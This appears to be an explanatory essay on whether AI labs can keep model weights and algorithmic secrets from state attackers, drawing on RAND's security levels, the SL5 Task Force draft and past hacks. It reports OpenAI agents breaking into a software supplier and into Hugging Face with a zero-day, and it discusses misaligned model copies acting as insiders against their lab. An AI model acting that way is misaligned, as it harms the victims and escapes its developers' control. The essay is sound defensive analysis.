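The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 whose contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In its design, the lab's most sensitive work happens on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, the weights sit in more isolated "weight enclaves", each within a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

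The design has no public-facing part, so it avoids the problem of a popular chatbot's output. It is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research and gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling access. The cap also works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Otherwise, the draft says, a lab would need different controls.

Brundage's vault therefore looks achievable for an unreleased model but much harder for one that millions of people use. Even a vault for an unreleased model is some way off, since security reviews reportedly put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. In 2026 the think tank IFP recommended drawing up guidelines for protecting weights and testing them in a government facility, which would at least show whether the design works.

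### Secrets small enough to say aloud

Brundage does not expect the vault to protect algorithmic secrets, and he suspects that trying to protect a large share of them would cost too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that these secrets lack a "size defense". A limit of 1 gigabyte of outgoing data a day would still let through more than a million copies of a 100-word description of a new training method. The team lists 44 ways to obtain such secrets. The experts they consulted rated human routes, such as careless conversations and conference talks, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

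Some secrets are harder to steal, such as a complete training system, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A thief who learns the main idea may still struggle to make it work. Rivals can work out other methods from a model's behaviour without stealing anything, and a lab gains little by guarding a method that competitors will discover within weeks.

A method can be worth more than a model to a thief with enough chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, which accounts for much of the usefulness of modern chatbots. Someone who stole that idea before it was public would not have had a working model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. A small state without large data centres would get much more from stealing the weights.

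The Microsoft and SolarWinds cases are good comparisons for the theft of such methods. The F-35 and OPM thefts are closer to weight theft in the volume of data taken, but neither victim could have tightly limited how fast all its data could leave and still worked normally.

### Fifty trusted employees

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a lab's model weights. Some insisted that a lab had to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 50 people direct access on an isolated network, the same number Nevo used in his calculation for Rodriguez and Harris. Assuming a 98 percent chance of no theft through each person, Nevo calculated about a 64 percent chance of at least one theft. The table applies the same method to other numbers of people.

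| People with access, each 98 percent trustworthy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18 percent |
| 20 | 33 percent |
| 50 | 64 percent |
| 100 | 87 percent |

Even if each person were about 99.8 percent likely to be trustworthy, a group of 50 would still have a 10 percent chance of including someone who wasn't, and no background check can measure honesty that precisely.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each person decides independently. But the same things influence everyone at a lab, such as a falling-out with management or a foreign service that starts recruiting there. The chance of a theft would be 2 percent if all 50 people would always make the same choice, and 100 percent if no two of them would ever both steal. Nevo's 64 percent lies between these limits.

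Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state runs a serious recruitment campaign at the lab. Each employee has a 19 percent chance of stealing during a campaign and a 0.1 percent chance otherwise. Each person is still about 98 percent trustworthy on average, but the chance of at least one theft drops to about 14 percent. But step 4 of the argument about AI labs assumes that a state has already made the lab its priority, and in this example a campaign makes a theft almost certain. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a lab should not judge its staff's resistance to spies by how they behave in years without a campaign.

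Requiring two people to approve any access helps considerably. If each person decides independently, Nevo's figures imply about a 26 percent chance that at least two of the 50 are willing to steal. Those two would also have to find each other, though a recruiter could arrange that. The rule fails if a colleague unknowingly helps the thief. At Google, someone who may or may not have known about the theft scanned Linwei Ding's badge while he was in China.

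Vetting is harder for labs than for spy agencies. Thiergart said in 2025 that American security clearances take too long for the industry, and that labs rely on many foreign staff whom they cannot replace. The SL5 draft has five levels of vetting and monitoring instead, but leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help. Aschenbrenner's case for government involvement is therefore stronger for vetting than it was for Microsoft's old keys and passwords. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's newer policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Colleagues can also help detect insiders. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying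 behaviour before the arrest.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Only one category, with five entries, is specific to AI. The others are familiar from the cases. FORCEDENTRY ran unauthorised code, the intruders at OPM used a contractor's password, and Storm-0558 used a stolen key to undermine a login system. SolarWinds was a supply chain attack, and Stuxnet crossed an air gap with an insider's help. A lab has to defend against all of these at once, while most of the victims were breached through only one or two.

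RAND also asked experts to rate how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. The ratings are for a victim with SL1 security, about that of an average technology company, unless the method is meant to beat a stronger defence. This makes them a poor guide to how a well-protected lab would fare. But RAND thought it might be underestimating top-tier states, because the public learns of only some of their operations and they may have methods nobody else knows about.

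Some of the 38 methods, such as side-channel attacks, played no known part in the famous operations. In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns a secret from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its power use or the sounds it makes. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about research in which a phone on a desk could identify a password from the sound of typing. The experts disagreed widely about how practical such attacks are. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices and microphones from its secure areas, which would stop the attack Nevo described and keep out a phone infected with Pegasus.

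Nevo said in 2024 that machine-learning software was far less secure than other software. Much of that concern still holds. Since then, attackers have compromised several packages that AI developers use, and in 2026 OpenAI's own agents twice broke through the service that supplied their software. The gaps in confidential computing suggest that the chips' security still lags too. But it isn't clear that machine learning is still unusually insecure. The axios package that reached OpenAI is ordinary web software, and Microsoft's email and document servers have also had very serious flaws. A fair comparison would count the flaws in similar amounts of code that people had examined equally closely.

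The comparison matters less if a lab keeps most of this software away from the weights. The SL5 draft allows only minimal, approved, signed code inside a weight enclave. Engineers could still use large, fast-changing packages for experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. They would lose some convenience, but a flaw in one of those packages would no longer give an attacker direct access to the weights.

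A top-tier state can also obtain zero-days without looking for them. Nevo pointed out that Chinese rules require researchers and companies with any presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. He thought capable attackers could also break into the systems researchers use to report flaws to software makers. A lab that installs every update promptly would still be exposed to those flaws until the maker released a fix.

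### What a thief would pay

Stuxnet reportedly cost roughly $1 billion. In 2025, Brundage expected training runs to cost more than that soon, if they didn't already. The Stuxnet figure is poorly sourced, and there is no good public figure for training today's best models. But Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, cost nearly $200 million to train. If costs have only doubled each year since, a model trained at the end of 2026 would cost about $1.6 billion.

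A state that would spend $1 billion to delay a rival's centrifuges might well spend as much to obtain such a model. But the model's value to a thief depends on whether there are cheaper ways to get something similar, which there may be, and not on what the lab paid. If a $1 billion operation had a one in four chance of success, the state should expect to spend $4 billion for each model it stole, while with enough chips it could train its own for $1.6 billion. It could also copy some of the model's skills by questioning it, or wait for a rival company to catch up, since Brundage thought in 2025 that no leading company was more than a few months ahead.

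These alternatives are less attractive to a state that cannot buy enough chips or that thinks a few months could decide the race. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to steal models that can automate AI research, or to stop rivals from having them. The price of training will not deter such a government, just as Stuxnet's makers were not seeking a commercial return.

Most attempts would also cost far less than $1 billion. Nevo budgets up to $10 million for an OC4 operation, the routine work of a leading state service, which is about 0.6 percent of $1.6 billion. RAND adds that such services already have staff, tools and stocks of zero-days, so each extra operation costs them much less than it would a newcomer. A lab should therefore expect many moderately expensive attempts before, or instead of, one on the scale of Stuxnet. It cannot rely on cost to deter these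 attempts unless its defences make attacking much more expensive.

### Does AI make the old cases a poor guide?

Skilled people did most of the work in the famous operations, and finding flaws was slow and expensive. In May 2025, Thiergart reported that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, a task specialists had considered hard for AI. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had found and used a zero-day in the course of breaking into Hugging Face.

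The old cases are now a poor guide to who can mount such an attack. If AI makes zero-day exploits easy to develop, groups that could never have built FORCEDENTRY may be able to build something similar. The OC1 to OC5 scale will also need revising, since it ranks attackers largely by how many people they have.

AI also leaves less time to install fixes. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives a lab seven days to install critical updates on the systems that run its services. In 2021, before capable AI agents existed, other groups began attacking Exchange servers within three days of Microsoft's fix, so a lab could meet the SL3 benchmark and still install a fix after attacks have begun.

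Defenders can use the same tools. A leading lab has its newest models before outsiders do, and can use them to look for flaws in its own code and in the packages it depends on. When a lab reports a flaw and the maker fixes it, the fix may also remove a flaw from a state's stockpile. AI tools helped Hugging Face catch its intruder, but faster detection helps little if people do not act on the alerts. OpenAI's staff had failed to act on an earlier one.

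So far, the public evidence from 2026 that AI helps attackers is stronger than the evidence that it helps defenders, partly because a successful break-in is easier to see than one prevented by fixing a flaw. But an intruder who uses AI to get into an enclave still has to move the weights, a very large file, past a limit built into the hardware. These egress limits may therefore matter more as software becomes easier to break into, while algorithmic secrets, which they don't protect, may become relatively more exposed.

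The older cases also did not involve an asset that could help steal itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider, though their draft does not yet include measures specifically for it. A lab that automates its research may give thousands of copies of a model access to its code and methods. Nevo's calculation would not apply to these copies, because they are likely to behave alike. Adding a copy would raise the risk much less than adding an employee, but a fault in the model's training could turn all the copies against the lab at once.

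## Whether the cases show that no company can hold out

The public hears mainly about state break-ins that succeeded and that somebody later discovered. Victims rarely announce failed attempts, and they can't announce thefts they never noticed. Famous cases such as Pegasus, SolarWinds, Stuxnet and the Microsoft intrusions therefore can't show that a top-tier state always gets in, though anyone who reads about them one after another will probably conclude that it does.

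### What a list of known break-ins leaves out

Suppose the public knows of 19 state operations that succeeded against well-defended organisations and one that failed. The invented figures below describe two histories that would each lead to these counts.

| | States usually succeed | States usually fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 400 | 250 |
| Successes | 380 | 50 |
| Successes that become public | 19 (5 percent) | 19 (38 percent) |
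| Failures | 20 | 200 |
| Failures that become public | 1 (5 percent) | 1 (0.5 percent) |
| True success rate | 95 percent | 20 percent |

The odds of success on the public list equal the true odds multiplied by a ratio, the share of successes that become public divided by the share of failures that do. Nobody knows this ratio. If it is 1, the true success rate is 95 percent, the same as on the list. If successes are 76 times as likely as failures to become public, the true rate is 20 percent.

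Correcting for only one of the missing groups can make the estimate worse. In the history where states usually fail, someone who learned of every failure but no further successes would estimate a success rate of 9 percent (19 out of 219), while someone who learned of every hidden theft but no further failures would estimate 98 percent (50 out of 51). Many thefts do stay secret, as pessimists say, and so do many failures, as optimists say, but neither fact is enough to determine how often states succeed.

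Writers on AI also choose striking cases, and several of the victims had neglected basic defences. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, concluded that the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud was preventable. A success rate based on such victims is weak evidence of how a lab that has fixed those mistakes would fare.

A state might still breach a lab even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. RAND warned that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. At 20 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one will often stop others like it. But a state that can keep trying doesn't need a success rate near 95 percent on each attempt.

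### Ladish's evidence from leaked NSA records

In his 2024 talk, Ladish said that victims never detect most attacks by states. As evidence, he said that most of the targets listed in leaked NSA records have never appeared in public reports. He didn't say which records he meant, but two leaks are plausible candidates.

The Shadow Brokers, a group that published hacking tools apparently taken from the NSA, also released a list of servers that the NSA had supposedly hacked between August 2000 and August 2010 (Schneier, 2016, *Another Shadow Brokers Leak*). The list covered 352 internet addresses in 49 countries and included 32 domain names ending in .edu, which mostly belong to universities. SecurityWeek quotes an expert who thought the owners had probably cleaned up most of these machines by 2016. But researchers found that some were still running the leaked tools at least six years after the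 last date on the list, probably without their owners ever having noticed.

The other candidate is the set of documents that Edward Snowden leaked. Gellman and Nakashima (2013) used a secret budget from that set to report, in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show*, that the NSA had active implants (hidden malware) on 68,975 machines in 2011. Very few of those intrusions can have made the news. But the article gives totals, not a list of victims, so nobody could use it to make the comparison that Ladish described. The 231 operations in the title are also not thefts, because the government's definition of "offensive" covered operations to disrupt or alter computers and data.

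Ladish's inference also has a gap, because victims may have detected attacks that never became public. Most of the companies hit by Operation Aurora said nothing, and governments hide their own operations even from their overseers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes Senator Carl Levin's 2010 complaint that the Defense Department had carried out several offensive cyber operations without reporting any of them to the Armed Services Committees.

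The weaker claim, that the public never learns of most state operations, has better support. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but it concerns the most capable attackers, whereas the Shadow Brokers' list includes many old university servers that may have had little protection.

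None of this evidence shows how often states fail. A list of hacked servers leaves out those the NSA tried and failed to hack. But the budget describes Iran, North Korea, China and Russia as the "most challenging targets", so the agency evidently found some targets harder than others.

### "Any target" and "every target"

Advanced states may be able to compromise "almost any target," as Ladish claims, but the expense forces them to choose which ones to attack. Suppose a state can afford ten top-priority operations a year, and 1,000 companies have something worth stealing. The state might be able to break into any one of them, but it would leave 990 alone, and those companies could not take their clean records as proof of good security.

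The NSA's budget shows that even one of the best-funded agencies in the world had to choose among targets. According to Gellman and Nakashima, its programme for breaking into foreign networks had a staff of 1,870, but in 2011 it made full use of only 8,448 of its implanted machines, or about 12 percent, because it had too few people to operate them all. The agency was already introducing an automated system that could manage "potentially millions of implants", and AI agents that can do an operator's work would further ease the shortage of operators.

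A state's limited capacity for attacks protects organisations that are low on its list of targets. Ladish thought SL4 might be enough for a company at number 400 on China's list, but that a company at the top would need SL5. He expected the leading AI companies to be at the top. There are so few of them that a state that cared enough could target them all.

A state that would be content with any frontier model needs to steal from only one lab, so all of them have to hold out to stop it. If each of five labs has an independent 80 percent chance of holding out, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Brundage thought, the least secure lab might have a model nearly as good as the best one. This is one reason Ladish favoured some centralisation of AI development, although he also worried about giving a government exclusive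 control of it.

But "almost any target" describes targets as their owners defend them now, and Ladish didn't conclude that a lab could never become an exception. If a lab became a foreign state's top target, its own government might also give it higher priority and help defend it, though that won't necessarily happen. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against later events and found that commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

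### Keys, nuclear weapons and trading strategies

A single company that kept a secret despite a top-tier state's best efforts to steal it would disprove the rule that no company can hold out. Brundage and Aschenbrenner suggest three kinds of secret that people have protected well. These are good counterexamples only if a top-tier state tried hard to steal them and their owners used them about as heavily as a lab uses a model.

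Brundage says that companies routinely protect the root keys of certificate authorities, even though a thief could do billions of dollars' worth of damage with them. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites. Browsers trust a site if its certificate can be traced back to one of these keys, so a thief could impersonate a bank or an email provider.

Attackers have targeted this system, but they have often found ways around the keys. RAND describes a long-running operation, discovered in 2012, that forged a Microsoft certificate by exploiting a weakness in MD5, an outdated way of computing a short fingerprint of a file. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so a false certificate with the same fingerprint as a genuine one appears to be signed. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, used the company's own systems to issue hundreds of false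 certificates, including one for Google that someone then used to spy on people in Iran. A state with options like these has less need to steal a well-guarded root key, so the keys' good record is only modest evidence that a state couldn't steal one.

Billions of people depend on root keys, but the authorities that hold them typically keep them offline and bring them out only occasionally, to sign the lesser keys used every day. A lab's servers, by contrast, use a model's weights to produce every word of every answer. The comparison is still useful because authorities protect root keys with hardware security modules, devices that sign things with a key without ever revealing it. RAND recommends developing similar devices for AI models. The principle works for root keys, but it is much harder to apply to terabytes of weights running on many chips than to one tiny file.

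Brundage also points out that nobody has attacked San Francisco or New York with a nuclear weapon, although plenty of people would like to. He credits this partly to enormous spending on security, which has made stealing a weapon less attractive than building one. But the states capable of an OC5 operation mostly have nuclear weapons already, so they don't need to steal them. Before the Soviet Union had the bomb, it wanted the design, which its spies obtained from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. This fits Brundage's broader view quite well, since the spies took ideas rather than a large, heavy object. But weights can be copied without anything going missing, so their theft is harder to notice than a warhead's.

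Brundage anticipates the objection that nuclear weapons are easy to guard because nobody uses them. He replies that they must always be ready for use, and that governments have spent billions of dollars making this compatible with security. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks security always makes a thing useless, but a missile ready to launch doesn't have to exchange data with millions of strangers every day. Governments also guard these weapons with soldiers, so the example counts against the claim that no defence can work but has little bearing on whether a company can hold out alone.

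The quantitative trading firms Aschenbrenner cites are at least companies, and their strategies resemble a lab's algorithmic secrets. They have also become more like AI labs since he wrote. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* reports that two of them, Jane Street and HRT, now train their own models in their own data centres. These models are more like a lab's unreleased model than a public chatbot, because the firms build them for their own trading.

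There is no public sign that a top-tier state has made stealing trading strategies a priority. A strategy tends to lose its value once others copy it, and a state has easier ways to make or raise money. Trading firms worry more about rivals and departing employees, and even there their record isn't perfect. In 2024 Jane Street sued Millennium, alleging that two former traders had taken a valuable strategy with them; the firms later settled. Trading firms' success shows that a company can profit from secrets for years in a competitive industry, but not that it can keep them from a foreign intelligence service.

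None of these examples meets both conditions. Nevo said there was information that states had wanted and failed to get, which might provide better examples, but he didn't name any to Rodriguez and Harris. The best counterexamples may be secret for the same reason that failed attempts are missing from the public list. An intelligence service has no reason to announce that it failed, and a company that stopped one may not want to explain how.

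### Positions since 2022

| Who | When | Can a lab keep its secrets from a top-tier state? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum commenters | 2022 | No, and nor can the largest technology companies | Treaties or deterrence instead |
| Ladish | 2022, 2024 | Perhaps, with extraordinary effort | Heavy government involvement |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Not on its own | Something like a government project |
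| Nevo | 2024 | It is a matter of degree | More investment in many layers of defence |
| RAND's experts | 2024 | Anything from yes, with SL3, to never | Disputed |
| Brundage | 2025 | Weights yes, most algorithmic secrets no | Shared research and some public money |
| SL5 Task Force | 2026 | Weights yes, by 2028 or 2029 | An isolated network, perhaps government vetting |

One commenter on Ladish and Heim's 2022 essay thought that labs could keep out most attackers, but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from copying at least their source code, because there were too many possible insiders and suppliers. This commenter expected treaties or mutual deterrence to be necessary. Another doubted that even the largest technology companies could stop a motivated attacker linked to one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A third, who had worked at two such companies,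 noted that even the NSA and CIA had failed to keep out all moles. This commenter thought real security would require designing hardware and software in-house and having every change approved by more people than the largest number of moles one could expect.

Ladish agreed that an ordinary company would fail. He called the idea that an extraordinary effort could succeed an "untested hypothesis". He thought the hypothesis was important to test because many plans for developing AI safely depend on keeping the AI secure.

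Two years later, the experts whom RAND consulted largely agreed about weak attackers and about what SL1 and SL2 should include. They disagreed over details of SL3 and more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and a lab's culture. Some of the disagreement may arise because the experts see different kinds of cases that don't become famous. RAND interviewed national security officials, who may know of secret thefts, and security staff at AI companies, who know about attacks they blocked. RAND does not report which experts held which view, so this explanation is only a guess.

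RAND's pessimistic statement is narrower than the claim that no company can hold out. RAND thought that nobody using *off-the-shelf* products and standard industry practice could currently defend an *internet-connected* system against a determined and capable state. A lab could change both conditions, though at great expense.

A later online discussion raised similar conditions. One participant expected attackers to succeed against anything that needs internet access or that thousands of people can reach, and thought both would be true of a deployed model's weights. Another proposed securing the weights well enough that one of China's three highest-priority hacking operations in a given year would have at most a 10 to 20 percent chance of stealing them within two years. A third, who had worked in security, thought this was unrealistic for any file in regular use. This person said companies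 would never accept the necessary isolation and would instead adopt a weaker substitute and pretend it was just as good.

If security is a matter of degree, as Nevo holds, such numbers are more useful than a yes-or-no answer. An 80 percent chance of holding out for two years allows a risk of theft of about 11 percent a year. If the risk is 5 percent a month, a lab has a 74 percent chance of protecting a model for six months, but only a 29 percent chance of protecting it for two years. A 74 percent chance of six months' protection might be enough for a model that will soon be replaced by a better one. It would not be enough for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because such a model stays dangerous after better ones appear, as Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris.

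In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner described labs as far from any such standard. He wrote that they could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies" (amateurs who use other people's hacking tools), let alone North Korea or China's Ministry of State Security. This is evidence of how little labs had done, but it doesn't show how much a company could do. His claim that only government help will suffice needs a separate argument about what only governments can provide.

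A lab normally tests its defences by hiring people to attack them, but Ladish thought state hackers were much better than the best people a lab could hire. State hackers can also do things that would be illegal for a contractor, such as planting a spy among the staff or compromising a supplier's software. Yet he favoured some kind of partnership with the government over handing it the whole problem, because hackers had broken into the NSA and the FBI too, and most of the best defenders worked at technology companies that could pay them more.

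Brundage is optimistic about protecting weights but not most algorithmic secrets, so his disagreement with the pessimists is largely about which secrets to defend. He wants governments to pay for some of the research, because a company doing it alone would slow itself down while its rivals benefited from what it learned. Most of these writers want government help, but they differ on whether that means research funding, testing and vetting, or control of the whole project.

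Events since then have not settled the matter. The SL5 Task Force's 2026 draft is a plan, and no lab has shown that it works. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that no frontier developer could stop the most sophisticated state attackers. This fits every position in the table except the view that SL3 is enough, and even someone who holds that view could reply that labs have not fully reached SL3.

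A government could test Ladish's hypothesis by having its best hackers attack a lab that had agreed to the exercise. Unlike the public list of break-ins, the results would include every failure as well as every success. It would take many attempts to learn much, though. If ten independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The testers might also hold back their most valuable zero-days to avoid revealing them, which would make the lab look safer than it was.
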